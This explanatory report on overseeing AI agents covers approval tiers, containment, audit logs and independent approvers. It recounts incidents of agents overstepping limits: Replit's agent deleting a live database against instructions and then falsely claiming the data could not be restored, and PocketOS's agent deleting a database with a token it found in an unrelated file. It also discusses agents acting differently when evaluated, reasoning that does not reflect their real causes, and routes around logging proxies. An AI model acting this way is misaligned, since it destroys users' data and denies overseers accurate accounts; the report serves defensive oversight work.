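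The usual answer is to require approval only where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, divides actions into three tiers. The agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions alone. It also carries out medium-risk actions, but tells someone. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person. The UT Austin slides use five tiers, which would look something like this for the purchasing agent:

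| Tier | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Only reads | Open the invoice and look up the supplier | Automatic, with limited credentials |
| Changes its own workspace, reversibly | Draft a payment order | Automatic |
| Changes something shared, reversibly | Put the draft in the department's payment queue | Automatic, with a notice to staff |
| Has consequences outside the company | Pay €18,400 to the account on the supplier list | One person approves the exact order |
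| Destructive or irreversible | Delete the supplier's payment history | Two people approve, or an emergency procedure applies |

Tiers save time. If the company pays 1,000 invoices a month and each approval takes five minutes, approving all of them takes about 83 hours. If only 30 need approval, it takes two and a half hours, and Daniel has time to compare each account number with the supplier list.

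The company's existing rule requires approval for payments above €10,000 and is based only on size. A €9,900 payment to an account that nobody has used before therefore needs no approval, although it may well be riskier than an €18,400 payment to a supplier of ten years. The agent could also avoid approval by splitting the €18,400 invoice into two payments of €9,200, so the gate should add up related payments before assigning a tier.

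Whether an action needs approval beforehand depends partly on whether a reviewer could still undo it afterwards. Zhang's operator could remove an unwanted trading rule eight days later and stop it causing further trades. Maya's company learned of the wrong account after a week, when the money was already gone. A notice after the event is therefore reasonable for a draft in the payment queue, but not for the transfer itself.

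When an action has to wait for approval, AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. For a payment, the safe default is not to pay. The UT Austin slides also say that an approver's absence must never count as permission. For actions that can't wait, they suggest an emergency procedure with stricter proof of identity, fuller records and a review afterwards.

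Small teams may not have a second person to approve an action. Nash and Poland warn that if security rules stop work whenever a colleague is at lunch, people will break them, for instance by borrowing passwords. They suggest letting any other authorized colleague repeat the earlier step and take responsibility for it. If the only supervisor in the office has verified an invoice, a purchasing officer can verify it again, and the supervisor can then authorize the payment. For very small branches, the maker of the RGL250 suggested giving one manager two identities. This would satisfy a check that the two names differ, but one person would still perform both steps. Nash and Poland assume that some banks accepted this because a small branch had other controls that would expose any abuse.

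Agents make it a little easier for people who work alone to separate proposing an action from approving it. Zhang's operator had no colleague, but the agent's changes needed the operator's approval during the first weeks, and the operator blocked two that seemed unwise. A sole trader could likewise approve payments that an agent proposes. This doesn't meet the strict condition, because the owner controls the agent, and GitHub wouldn't count such an approval. It also doesn't protect against a dishonest owner, which matters if the money belongs to clients. But an owner who compares the account number with an earlier invoice can still catch a garbled number or a forged email.

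## The case for limiting what agents can do before relying on logs

Daniel can compare 30 account numbers a month with the supplier list, but an agent makes most of its tool calls without anyone's approval. If one of those calls does damage, people can use the log only to investigate it afterwards. Some security specialists therefore want companies to restrict agents first. They would give each agent narrow permissions, isolate it from other systems, cap its spending and delay its riskiest actions, so that a mistake does little damage or someone can still undo it.

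The main official statement of this view is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency in the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced its release on 1 May. The six agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and, until security practices mature, to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. By that standard, Maya's company shouldn't let an agent pay an €18,400 invoice at all.

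### How much happens before anyone reads the log

If an agent makes two tool calls a second and the company reviews the log once a day, up to 172,800 calls can accumulate before anyone looks. An hourly review reduces that number to 7,200, and an automatic alert after one minute reduces it to 120.

The number of calls an agent makes is only a rough guide to the damage. Most calls read data, but a single call can delete a database. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that a coding agent deleted the files. At two calls a second, an agent would make only 206 calls in that time.

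A spending limit makes the worst case easier to calculate, because the loss can't exceed the daily limit multiplied by the number of days until someone notices:

| Daily limit | Someone notices after 7 days | Someone notices after 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| €20,000 | €140,000 | €20,000 |
| €2,000 | €14,000 | €2,000 |

In this example, lowering the limit helps slightly more than adding a daily review. The lower limit also works if the reviewer is on holiday or misses the payment.

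Reviewers may well overlook a harmful action in an agent's logs. The guidance warns that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that their logs are often long, repetitive and loosely structured. It describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent relies on and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. Because these actions happen under the agent's trusted identity, the audit logs "appear legitimate and delay detection".

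### What the six agencies recommend

The guidance divides the risks into five categories:

| Category | What can go wrong | Example for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker uses its identity | It can change contracts as well as pay invoices |
| Design and configuration | The company sets the system up insecurely | The payment service checks permissions only when the agent starts |
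| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unforeseen way, or someone manipulates it | It skips a slow check to pay invoices on time |
| Structural | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | It accepts a wrong account number from the sub-agent |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an action | The logs of three agents don't fit together |

Most of the containment advice is familiar from other areas of computer security. An agent should have the least access its task requires, and should get a temporary credential for each high-impact action. Rate limits should interrupt tasks that run for too long. Companies should isolate high-risk agents from other systems. Agents should stop and ask a person when they are uncertain, but the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The agencies also want companies to begin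 with low-risk tasks and extend an agent's access gradually.

The agencies also ask for good identity systems and logs. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity and prove it afresh before every privileged call. Agents should produce comprehensive logs by default, but have no write access to the place that stores them. In another of the guidance's scenarios, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. The agencies therefore recommend requiring a person's approval before any logs are deleted. They also tell organisations to define in their policies who owns the risk and who is legally responsible.

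The guidance ranks containment above efficiency, but it doesn't rank containment above logging. The main argument for putting limits before logs is that a limit can prevent damage, while a log is mostly useful after the damage is done.

Narrow permissions are also harder to introduce than the advice suggests. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol. Of these, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. A company that follows the guidance may have to replace or modify many of its tools.

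### The invoice under a limit, a hold and a reversible entry

*Task-State Governance* (2026) divides actions into those that are reversible, those that a second action can compensate for, and those that are irreversible. It counts a completed financial settlement as irreversible. For Maya's invoice, a restriction therefore has to take effect before the money leaves.

Suppose the payment service refuses any transfer that would bring the total paid to a new account above €5,000. The order for €18,400 to the account ending in 7714 fails at 14:02, and the company keeps its money. If the agent tries four payments of €4,600 instead, only the first goes through. A refused order to an unknown account should prompt someone to ask where the account number came from, and the sources recorded in the log could lead them to the forged email that afternoon. Without the log, an employee might assume that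 the supplier has changed banks and raise the limit. However, the limit would also block larger payments to genuine new suppliers, and it would let through a fake invoice for €4,800.

A 24-hour hold would delay the transfer until 14:02 the next day. Because the company heard from the supplier only after a week, the hold helps only if someone checks the payment during that day. If the payment service notifies Daniel, he can compare the account with the supplier list and cancel the transfer. The log can help him before the money is lost by showing that the account number came from an email rather than the verified list.

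*Cordon* (2026) applies the same idea to agents' tool calls in general. It holds back effects on outside systems until it has checked the whole task against the user's intent, the agent's authority and company policy. After release, an effect can only be audited or compensated for.

The company could also stop the agent from moving money at all. The agent would enter the invoice in the company's ledger as payable to the account ending in 7714, and a person would start the payments every Friday. If Daniel notices the mistake on Thursday, a bookkeeper cancels the entry with an equal and opposite one and enters the invoice again with the correct account. Both the mistake and the correction stay in the books. If the agent has made 40 entries from forged emails, the log helps the bookkeeper find them all. After Friday's payments, a new entry corrects the books but doesn't recover the €18,400 from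 the fraudster.

This limit applies to undo functions generally. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving the state of a system before every destructive action, but acknowledges that this can't recall a sent email or undo a request to another company's service. Tallam proposes that companies classify actions in advance by whether they can be compensated for, and require explicit authorization for those that can't. Undoing one agent's work can also mean changing the work of other agents that acted on its results. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found that only 27 (about 6%) offered any kind of rollback, and that undoing effects on outside systems was rarer still.

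Jing's sandbox stopped 27 attacks that the approval system had let through, which is some of the better experimental evidence for restricting agents. Real incidents also support restricting them.

### Three agents that could do too much

#### Replit, July 2025

Replit's agent erased SaaStr's live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. According to Fortune (2025), the agent later admitted that it had run unauthorized commands and violated an instruction not to proceed without human approval. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had not given that approval.

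Much of the public evidence comes from Lemkin's posts, which include the agent's statements about itself, including the false claim that nobody could restore the data. LatestLY reproduces a post in which Lemkin says "the rollback did work", but accounts differ on how the data was recovered. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, whereas *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) credits the platform's rollback function.

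Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded mostly with measures to limit the damage an agent could do. Replit began separating development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback systems and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. NDTV reports that Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation into what had happened.

#### Amazon, December 2025

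In the Financial Times article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption. Four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro make changes and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them. The engineers had not required a second person's approval, although Amazon normally would.

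Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and said any developer tool could have caused the same problem. It described the event as extremely limited, affecting one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions. Afterwards it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

The newspaper also reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon first said this incident hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service, then called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

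Amazon's postmortem is internal, so outsiders have to weigh the company's public statement against accounts from anonymous sources. A good log could show which identity deleted the environment and whether anyone approved it, but not whether to call this a user's error or an AI's. The two sides disagree on that even though they largely agree that an engineer's permissions were too broad and that Kiro used them.

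The wording of such records can become part of a dispute. Fortune (2026) describes an internal Amazon document about later outages that originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor. According to CNBC, someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss the document. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI tools, and that AI wasn't the cause. The deletion may have been a correction, but someone who read only the final version wouldn't have known that AI's role had been in question.

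#### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. Its founder, Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how a coding agent ran into a login problem during a routine task in a test environment. The agent found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database at Railway, the company's hosting provider, in nine seconds. Nobody had asked for a deletion, and Railway's API didn't require confirmation.

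In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab explains that the request carried a valid token, so the system treated it like any other automated request. A record of such a request shows an authorized customer deleting its own data. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and complains that Railway's tokens can't be restricted. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers narrower tokens, but concedes that its sign-up process made it easy to create one with full access.

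Crane and Abdelwahab also disagreed about the backups. Crane wrote that the deletion had destroyed them and that the newest usable copy was three months old. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway has since recovered all the data. A person who deleted a database through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Railway later extended this period to deletions requested by programs (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so 48 hours would have been more than enough.

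*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* compares the Replit and PocketOS cases with a third, in which an agent deleted the database of DataTalks.Club along with its automatic backups. In each case, instructions failed to stop the agent, and a copy or function it could not reach saved the data. This is good evidence for containment, but sudden, visible damage is more likely to be reported in the news. An agent that slightly overpaid suppliers for a year would be much less likely to be reported, and preventing such overpayments might depend more on logs.

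### What a log adds to the limits

Suppose the purchasing agent overpays 30 invoices a month by €200 each. No payment breaches a limit, and none looks urgent enough to hold, but the company loses €72,000 in a year. Records are well suited to detecting slow misuse like this because a delay in finding it matters less. Comparing the payment records with the agreed prices each month would reveal the overpayments after the company had lost about €6,000.

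Limits also depend on records. A daily cap can't work unless the payment service records what the agent has already spent. To choose the right cap, the company needs to know what the agent normally does. If the log shows that the agent has never paid a new supplier more than €3,000, a limit of €20,000 is needlessly high. If most refused payments turn out to be for genuine invoices, the limit is probably too low. The six agencies advise companies to review actions that a safeguard blocked, and to use continuous evaluation when deciding whether to give an agent more or less autonomy.

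After an incident, records from other systems can replace lost data. While the PocketOS database was missing, Crane helped customers reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Records also help when the harm is small and affects someone other than the agent's user. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that was reserving classes for its user through an Australian gym's booking system. It removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change. A spending limit would not have helped, but a record of the customer's name and place on the list would let the gym restore that place.

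Liability also depends on records, because knowing that a limit failed isn't enough to determine who has to pay. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes insurance based on promises that can be checked against records, such as that an agent won't take destructive action without consent. In the Replit case, a breach would have been provable if the provider had classified the database tool as destructive and recorded that it ran without authorization.

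For a broad command, the proposal can establish whether a user approved the exact text, but not which files the command would delete or whether the user agreed to lose each of them. A record can also be missing, and no insurer could resolve that from the log alone.

### Whether being found out deters anyone

An employee who knows that an accountant will read the payment records has a reason not to steal. This deterrent works before any damage occurs, which weakens the objection that logs always come too late. It works only if the record identifies the employee and somebody is likely to read it, so records from the shared "finance-ops" account would provide little deterrence.

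A software agent has no salary or reputation to lose, so punishment may not deter it. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) tested punishment in a simulated society of AI agents, where the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. But 54 of the 57 sanctions went to one agent, Anchor, whose profile included an instruction to create conflict. Anchor treated being reported as more conflict and carried on. The experiment mainly shows that punishment didn't outweigh one agent's instructions, and an agent instructed to avoid sanctions might behave differently.

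The six agencies also note that agents may change their behaviour when they are being evaluated. Telling an agent that it is being watched might therefore make it more careful. If so, its good behaviour while watched would reveal little about how it behaves elsewhere, and the company would still need the limits. After an incident, the company can change the agent's instructions or remove its access, but these repairs don't depend on the agent fearing anything.

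Deterrence seems more likely to work on the people who build and run agents, because they can lose customers, jobs and lawsuits, and they choose the permissions. In another of the simulation's studies, the cheating was done by an operator, not an agent. Replit and Railway each announced changes within about a week of a public complaint by an angry customer with a large audience, which suggests that companies care about exposure. An operator that keeps the only log, and can edit it, has much less to fear from an audit.

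## Whether an unaltered log is complete and true

Suppose Maya's company sends a checkpoint of its log to the outside accountant every 15 minutes, and nobody has tampered with anything. Every signature is valid and every hash matches. The investigator searches the log for the missing €18,400 payment and doesn't find it, although the bank statement shows that the money left the account.

An advocate of signed logs could say that the log still helps the investigator rule out a later cover-up, because whoever left the payment out had to do so within 15 minutes, long before the supplier complained. A sceptic could answer that a bug can leave a payment out just as quickly, and that the company has protected a log nobody should rely on. Kühlewind and Birkholz start from the sceptic's question of whether an agent's recorded actions faithfully represent what it did.

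### What a valid signature supports

Much of the disagreement comes from treating four properties of a record as one.

| Property | What it means for a payment record | What a valid signature contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | The content is the same as when somebody signed it | Strong evidence, if the checker has the right public key |
| From the stated source | The purchasing agent's recorder wrote it | Evidence that someone with the recorder's key signed it |
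| True | The sum really went to the account in the record | Only the identity of whoever vouches for it |
| Part of a complete set | The log contains every payment the agent made | Nothing |

A log can have any combination of these properties. For example, a careful clerk's spreadsheet may list every payment correctly even though anyone in the office could edit it, while a signed log may omit half of the payments. Checkpoints help with the last row only for entries that somebody recorded.

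Whether a log is complete also depends on which events its reader needs. A log of every payment that went through is complete for bookkeeping, but an investigator who suspects an intruder would also want the refused attempts and the lookups that came before them.

### Where to record an action

A company can record the agent's work in at least four places, and an action can escape each of them in a different way.

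| Recording point | What it sees | How an action can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent | The email the agent read, the payment the model proposed and the answer that came back | The agent starts a script that pays separately, or crashes after paying but before writing the entry |
| A proxy on the tool connection | Every request and answer that passes between the agent and its tools | The agent takes another route, such as an open browser session or a key it found in a file |
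| The operating system | Which programs start, which files they open and which network addresses they contact | The work happens on another machine, or several payments share one encrypted connection |
| The receiving service | The order as it arrived and what the service did with it | The agent pays through a different service, or the service fails to record the order |

A recorder inside the agent is the only one of the four that can easily connect the forged email to the payment. But it runs in the same program as the agent, so a crash or a takeover affects both. Writing one entry before each call and another after it reduces the damage. If the log contains "about to pay €18,400" and no result, the investigator at least knows to ask the payment service what happened.

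A proxy is a separate program that forwards the agent's tool calls and keeps a copy of each one. A misled agent can't edit that copy, which for a payment includes the sum and the account number. But the proxy doesn't record what the tool does with a call, and a single call to "pay supplier" might produce three transfers. It also misses anything the agent does without its approved tools. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token from an unrelated file. If it had sent the deletion request directly, a proxy on its official connections might have recorded nothing.

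The operating system would record a script that bypasses the proxy, but in much less detail. Traffic to a payment service is normally encrypted, so the record shows that a program on the agent's machine contacted `payments.example` at 14:02, but not the amount or the account. Programs also reuse open connections, so thirteen payments can look the same as one.

The receiving service is closest to the actual payments, so its record is the best place to look for any missing from the agent's log. That record won't contain the forged email, and it covers only the orders sent to that service. Auditing an agent with access to 20 services therefore requires 20 such records.

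The restrictions described in the previous section can make a log more complete. If the proxy holds the payment credentials instead of the agent, and the network blocks every other route to the payment service, the agent can pay only through the proxy, which logs the payment. A payment service that refuses unlogged orders would have the same effect. In both cases, the company no longer relies on the agent to report what it does with that service.

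### What the Model Context Protocol provides

The tool connection would be a convenient place for a common logging standard, because so many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The protocol's development kits are downloaded more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). But MCP still lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging, Duraphe writes in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (30 September). Duraphe credits the latest release, of 28 July, with letting a company decide centrally which agents may reach which systems, but this control doesn't record what an agent does with its access.

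The criticism holds for logging but needs a qualification for tracing. A trace is a set of records from different programs that share an identifier, so someone can follow one request from program to program. Several tools already passed such identifiers through the Model Context Protocol. According to the developers' post on the release candidate, the specification now fixes the names of the fields that carry them, so one trace can follow a tool call through the tool server and on to whatever that server calls (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

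The July release, by contrast, deprecated MCP's Logging feature, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the feature as log messages from the tool server to the client, the program on the agent's side. It still works, but new software shouldn't use it. The developers suggest that tool servers instead write to "stderr", the stream where programs print error messages, or use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software. Under the project's new policy, at least 12 months must pass before a deprecated feature is removed.

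Auditors probably lose little with the old feature gone, because it didn't require servers to send any particular messages. The replacements don't meet auditors' needs either. Error output has no fixed format and goes wherever the operator directs it. OpenTelemetry has a format, but engineers mostly use traces to find slow or broken software and often keep only a sample to save storage. If Maya's company keeps one trace in ten, it can expect to have traces for one or two of 13 payments. Kühlewind and Birkholz add that existing ways of passing on trace identifiers would have to be extended to carry identity, delegation and the state of the agent's permissions.

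### Separate records from the user, the agent and the service

The 7 September 2026 version of Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture relies on separate records that the user's side, the agent and the payment service each keep, so that an auditor doesn't have to trust any one of them fully. Another type of record describes every change in what the agent may do, for example when Daniel approves a payment, a token expires or the company withdraws access. An auditor who reads these in order can work out what permissions the agent had at 14:02. A single snapshot wouldn't be enough, because an agent's authority can change several times during one task.

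The records would be hard to combine if each party used its own numbering. The draft therefore proposes an audit context that travels with every request. Simplified, and with Maya's details filled in, the start of a payment record might look like this:

```json
{
  "event_id": "payment-7",
  "trace_id": "maya-invoice-task",
  "parent_id": "maya-request-1",
  "actor": "purchasing-agent",
  "on_behalf_of": "maya"
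}
```

Every record of the task has the same `trace_id`, and its `parent_id` identifies the event that led to it. If the payment service has a record of an order whose parent event appears in nobody else's records, the order may have come from outside the task, or someone may have lost a record. A misled agent could attach a false context to its requests. The draft allows the authorization server to put the context inside the signed access token, so that the agent couldn't change it unnoticed.

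The draft's audit store is separate from the agent. It sends important records to a transparency log, an append-only log that outsiders can check, before they leave the operator's systems or as soon as the network permits. The draft also describes a simpler arrangement, in which each agent runs its own store and sends copies of its records to the other agent's store over their existing connection. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this requires more trust in whoever runs both the agent and its store. But if the payment service also ran an agent, it would have received the company's records at the time, and the company would have to explain any different version it produced later.

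#### Attesting the recorder

Signatures don't prevent the company from running a modified recorder that correctly signs every entry it writes but omits payments to one account. Attestation, which is optional in this design, addresses this problem.

In outline, a protected hardware component in the recording machine computes and signs a hash of the recorder's software. A separate verifier compares this hash with that of the approved version and signs the result. The recorder attaches the signed result, or a reference to it, to its records. If the company has altered the recorder, the hashes differ and the verifier can report the mismatch.

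Attestation is useful evidence about the software, but an approved version with a bug still produces the approved hash. It also doesn't help with a payment that never reaches the recorder. The draft counts an agent's signature on its own statement as attestation at the lowest level of assurance, so an auditor who reads "attested" has to ask by whom and on what evidence. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest also recording when hardware evidence is absent, since its absence may matter in an audit.

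#### Progress at the IETF

The architecture is an individual proposal, and its field names are placeholders. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a May request to the IETF for a session on whether to start a working group. The IETF declined it on 6 July, and the public history of the request gives no reason. In a May thread on an IETF mailing list, *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, Thomas Fossati had noted "quite a lot of overlap" with existing groups, including those for OAuth and WIMSE, which may or may not have influenced the decision.

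The session took place in November at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco, and Flanagan counts it among the discussions of agent identity there. The agenda reserved 30 of the 90 minutes for open discussion of the group's scope and charter, and barred presentations of particular technical solutions. The use cases covered consumers, companies that set up cloud services, and recorded audio and text. It is not yet clear whether a working group will follow. Even if one does, companies will probably wait years for a finished standard, but they can collect separate records before then.

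### Twelve payments in one log and thirteen in the other

At the end of March, the investigator compares the purchasing agent's log with the bank's statement. The log contains 12 payments totaling €96,400, while the statement contains 13 totaling €114,800.

The investigator matches the payments one by one, using the order number, sum and receiving account. Comparing only the counts could miss a discrepancy, because each side might lack a different payment and both would still total 12. Twelve payments match, and the €18,400 payment to the account ending in 7714 is left over.

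This proves that the two records disagree, but it doesn't yet show which is wrong or why:

- **The recorder lost the entry.** Other records of the task, such as the sub-agent's lookup, should still exist.
- **The agent paid by another route.** The operating system may have a record of a script or a browser session.
- **Someone else used the agent's access.** The payment service's record should show which token and key came with the order.
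- **The bank carried out one order twice.** Two of its 13 payments would then have the same order number, sum and account, which isn't the case here.

If the agent's log had 13 payments and the bank's had 12, the investigator would first check whether the bank had rejected an order, or had received one late on 31 March and booked it on 1 April.

Now suppose that both sides omit the payment. Each lists the same 12 payments, so comparing them reveals nothing wrong. The investigator needs a third source, and for money the account balance is a good one. If the account held €500,000 at the start of the month and had no other movements, 12 payments totalling €96,400 should leave €403,600. The actual balance is €385,200, which is €18,400 too low. To hide the payment, the bank would also have to falsify the balance, and the supplier would still be asking for its money.

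Many of an agent's other actions leave no such trace. If the agent copies a customer file and neither the agent's log nor the database's log records it, the original is still there and no balance is off. The company may learn of the copy only if the data turns up somewhere else. Reconciliation is therefore a much stronger check on payments than on access to information.

Two records are also worth more when they fail for different reasons. If the agent's log misses 5% of payments and the payment service's log misses 1%, and the failures are independent, both miss the same payment in

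```
0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005
```

or one case in 2,000. If instead one network fault causes all the payment service's losses, and the agent's log loses the same entries, both miss one payment in 100. And if the payment service simply imports its entries from the agent's log, the second record adds nothing. An auditor who sees two matching logs should find out whether one of them is a copy.

### Entries that disappear under load

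The agent's log may well lack the thirteenth payment without anyone having wanted to hide it. Jing, whose four-role system keeps a ledger of every decision and action, measured what happened when several programs wrote to that ledger at once:

| Programs writing at once | Share of entries lost | Missing from 1,000 entries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | About 97 |
| 4 | 21.93% | About 219 |
| 8 | 31.32% | About 313 |

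Jing also found 12 torn lines, where only part of an entry had survived. This can happen when two programs both find the end of the file and write at the same position, so one's entry overwrites the other's.

Signatures on the surviving entries would not have revealed most of this. A hash chain would reveal a lost entry only if the entry had been added to the chain before it was lost. If the program that builds the chain reads from the damaged file, it will produce a valid chain of the entries that remain.

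Jing fixed this by making each program lock the file, write its entry in a single operation and wait until the computer had stored it on disk. The log then lost no entries with one, two, four or eight writers, in five runs each. Each write took about 4.5 times as long. The delay would hardly matter for a payment, but it might for an agent that records thousands of small file operations, and engineers may be tempted to switch the safeguard off.

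The main benchmark did not reveal the fault. It ran actions one after another, and the ledger recorded every step. A company that tests its logging with a single agent could get the same perfect score, then lose a tenth of its entries when it starts a second copy of the agent. The ledger's reader also skipped damaged lines without a warning. Jing recommends a separate check that counts these lines, since otherwise nobody learns that the ledger is incomplete.

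These figures come from one ledger on one Windows computer, so we can't use them to estimate how much data other companies lose. Many databases already handle simultaneous writes properly. But the figures show that large losses can go unnoticed in a system whose designer cares a lot about auditing.

### The agent's account of its own work

The records discussed so far come from ordinary code that monitors the agent. Agents also write their own reports, and many users read only those. When the purchasing agent tells Maya "I've paid the invoice", a model has generated that sentence from whatever was in its context. The sentence may be true but omit what she most needs to know.

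Suppose the agent can't open the verified supplier list, takes the account number from an email instead and reports only that it has paid. The report is true but omits the failed lookup, which might have prompted its reader to phone the supplier. A recorder outside the model would have captured the failed call, and a simple program could compare the agent's report with the recorded failures and add any that it left out.

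An agent's stated reasons are harder to check than a record of its actions. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text may not show why the agent chose the wrong account. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models sample questions whose right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, including when A was wrong. Their written explanations defended the choice on other grounds and almost never mentioned the pattern.

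In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to models trained to reason at length. They added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, so in most cases someone reading the reasoning would not have learned why the answer changed.

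Both experiments used models that are now old, and answering a planted quiz question differs considerably from paying an invoice. In a long task, a model may have to write down intermediate steps to complete it, so the text might be a better guide to its actions. But the results are enough to reject the assumption that written reasoning is a faithful record by default. The purchasing agent might write "this account matches our records for the supplier" when the email actually determined its choice.

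Asking the agent afterwards what it did is probably worse. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database wrote its "confession" after the event, when it could read the earlier conversation and produce a plausible explanation, much as an outsider could. The agent that erased SaaStr's data wrongly reported that nobody could restore it. Such statements can suggest where to look, but an investigator has to check them against the tool calls.

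If the company has saved what the model read, an investigator can test the cause more directly by running the same model again in a closed test environment, 20 times with the forged email and 20 times without it. If the agent chooses the account ending in 7714 in 19 of the runs with the email and in none of the runs without it, the email very likely caused the mistake, whatever the agent wrote about its reasons. One run of each wouldn't be enough, because models often answer the same case differently each time. The test also requires the same version of the model, which the provider may have withdrawn by then.

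### Measuring how complete deployed logs are

The advocate and the sceptic could settle much of their disagreement if they knew what share of real agent actions never reaches the log, but companies rarely publish that figure. Tests of tampering, such as those by Bindschaedler and colleagues, don't measure it because they don't cover events that the recorder never received.

To estimate how many actions are missing from an agent's log, an investigator can pick payments from the bank's statement, emails from the mail server and changes from the database's own history, then look for each in the log. Checking entries from the log against the bank's records would reveal false entries but not missing ones.

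The other way is to plant actions. Engineers have agents carry out harmless test actions at known times and count how many appear in the log. If all *n* of them appear, the highest loss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is about

```
3 / n
```

If the company ran 3,000 test actions and none were missing from the log, it could be fairly confident that the log loses fewer than one action in 1,000. With 30 test actions, it could rule out only loss rates above roughly 10%, which is about the rate for Jing's ledger with two writers.

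The estimate applies only to actions that resemble the ones tested. The engineers would need to include difficult cases, such as a payment from a script, a payment through an open browser session, ten copies of the agent writing at once, and a crash between the order and the log entry. They should also report the result for each route separately, because a recorder that captured every ordinary tool call but no scripts would still have a high average if scripts were rare. For actions such as reading a local file, which no bank or mail server also records, planted tests may be the only evidence available.

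## Whether another AI system or a human reviewer is an independent check

Suppose the gate holds the €18,400 payment until an approver outside the purchasing agent's control accepts the exact order. The approver could be Daniel or a second AI model, and either might trust the same forged email that fooled the agent. A second check is much more useful if it tends to catch errors that the first one misses.

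Specialists disagree about which approver provides the best independent check. Some want a human to decide, because a person can phone the supplier and answer for the decision afterwards. Others consider a second model sufficient, since it can read every request in full and doesn't tire. Some would let only fixed code decide, because nothing written in an email can make it ignore a mismatched account number. Others would choose the approver based on the action.

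### Technical, managerial and incentive independence

Developers of critical software faced this problem long before AI agents. IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying software, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence between the people who build a program and those who check it. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) adapts these three kinds to AI systems, replacing financial independence with independence of incentives.

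| Form | What it requires | How a payment approver could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The verifier doesn't share the builder's conversation, reasoning or files, and may use a different model | It reads the purchasing agent's summary instead of the supplier list |
| Managerial | The builder's own process doesn't start, configure or stop the verifier | The purchasing agent decides which payments to send for checking |
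| Incentive | The verifier's goal doesn't depend on the builder's success | The company rates approvers by how many invoices they clear |

People can fail these tests as easily as software can. If Daniel's bonus depends on paying suppliers promptly, he has a reason to approve, even though nobody can order him to. An approver who passes all three tests can still make the same mistake as the agent, just as two strangers may misread an ambiguous invoice in the same way.

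### How shared mistakes weaken a second check

Suppose two approvers check every payment, and the money goes out only if both accept it. The first misses a share `p1` of the wrong payments and the second misses a share `p2`. The probability that both miss the same wrong payment is

```
P(both miss) = p1·p2 + r·sqrt(p1(1-p1)·p2(1-p2))
```

where `r` is the correlation between their misses. If `r` is 0, knowing that one approver missed a payment tells you nothing about the other. The first term is then the whole answer, and the second term adds the overlap that comes from shared mistakes. (The formula is the definition of correlation, rearranged.) With two miss rates of 10%, the second term is simply 0.09 times `r`:

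| Correlation `r` | Both miss | Out of 1,000 wrong payments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

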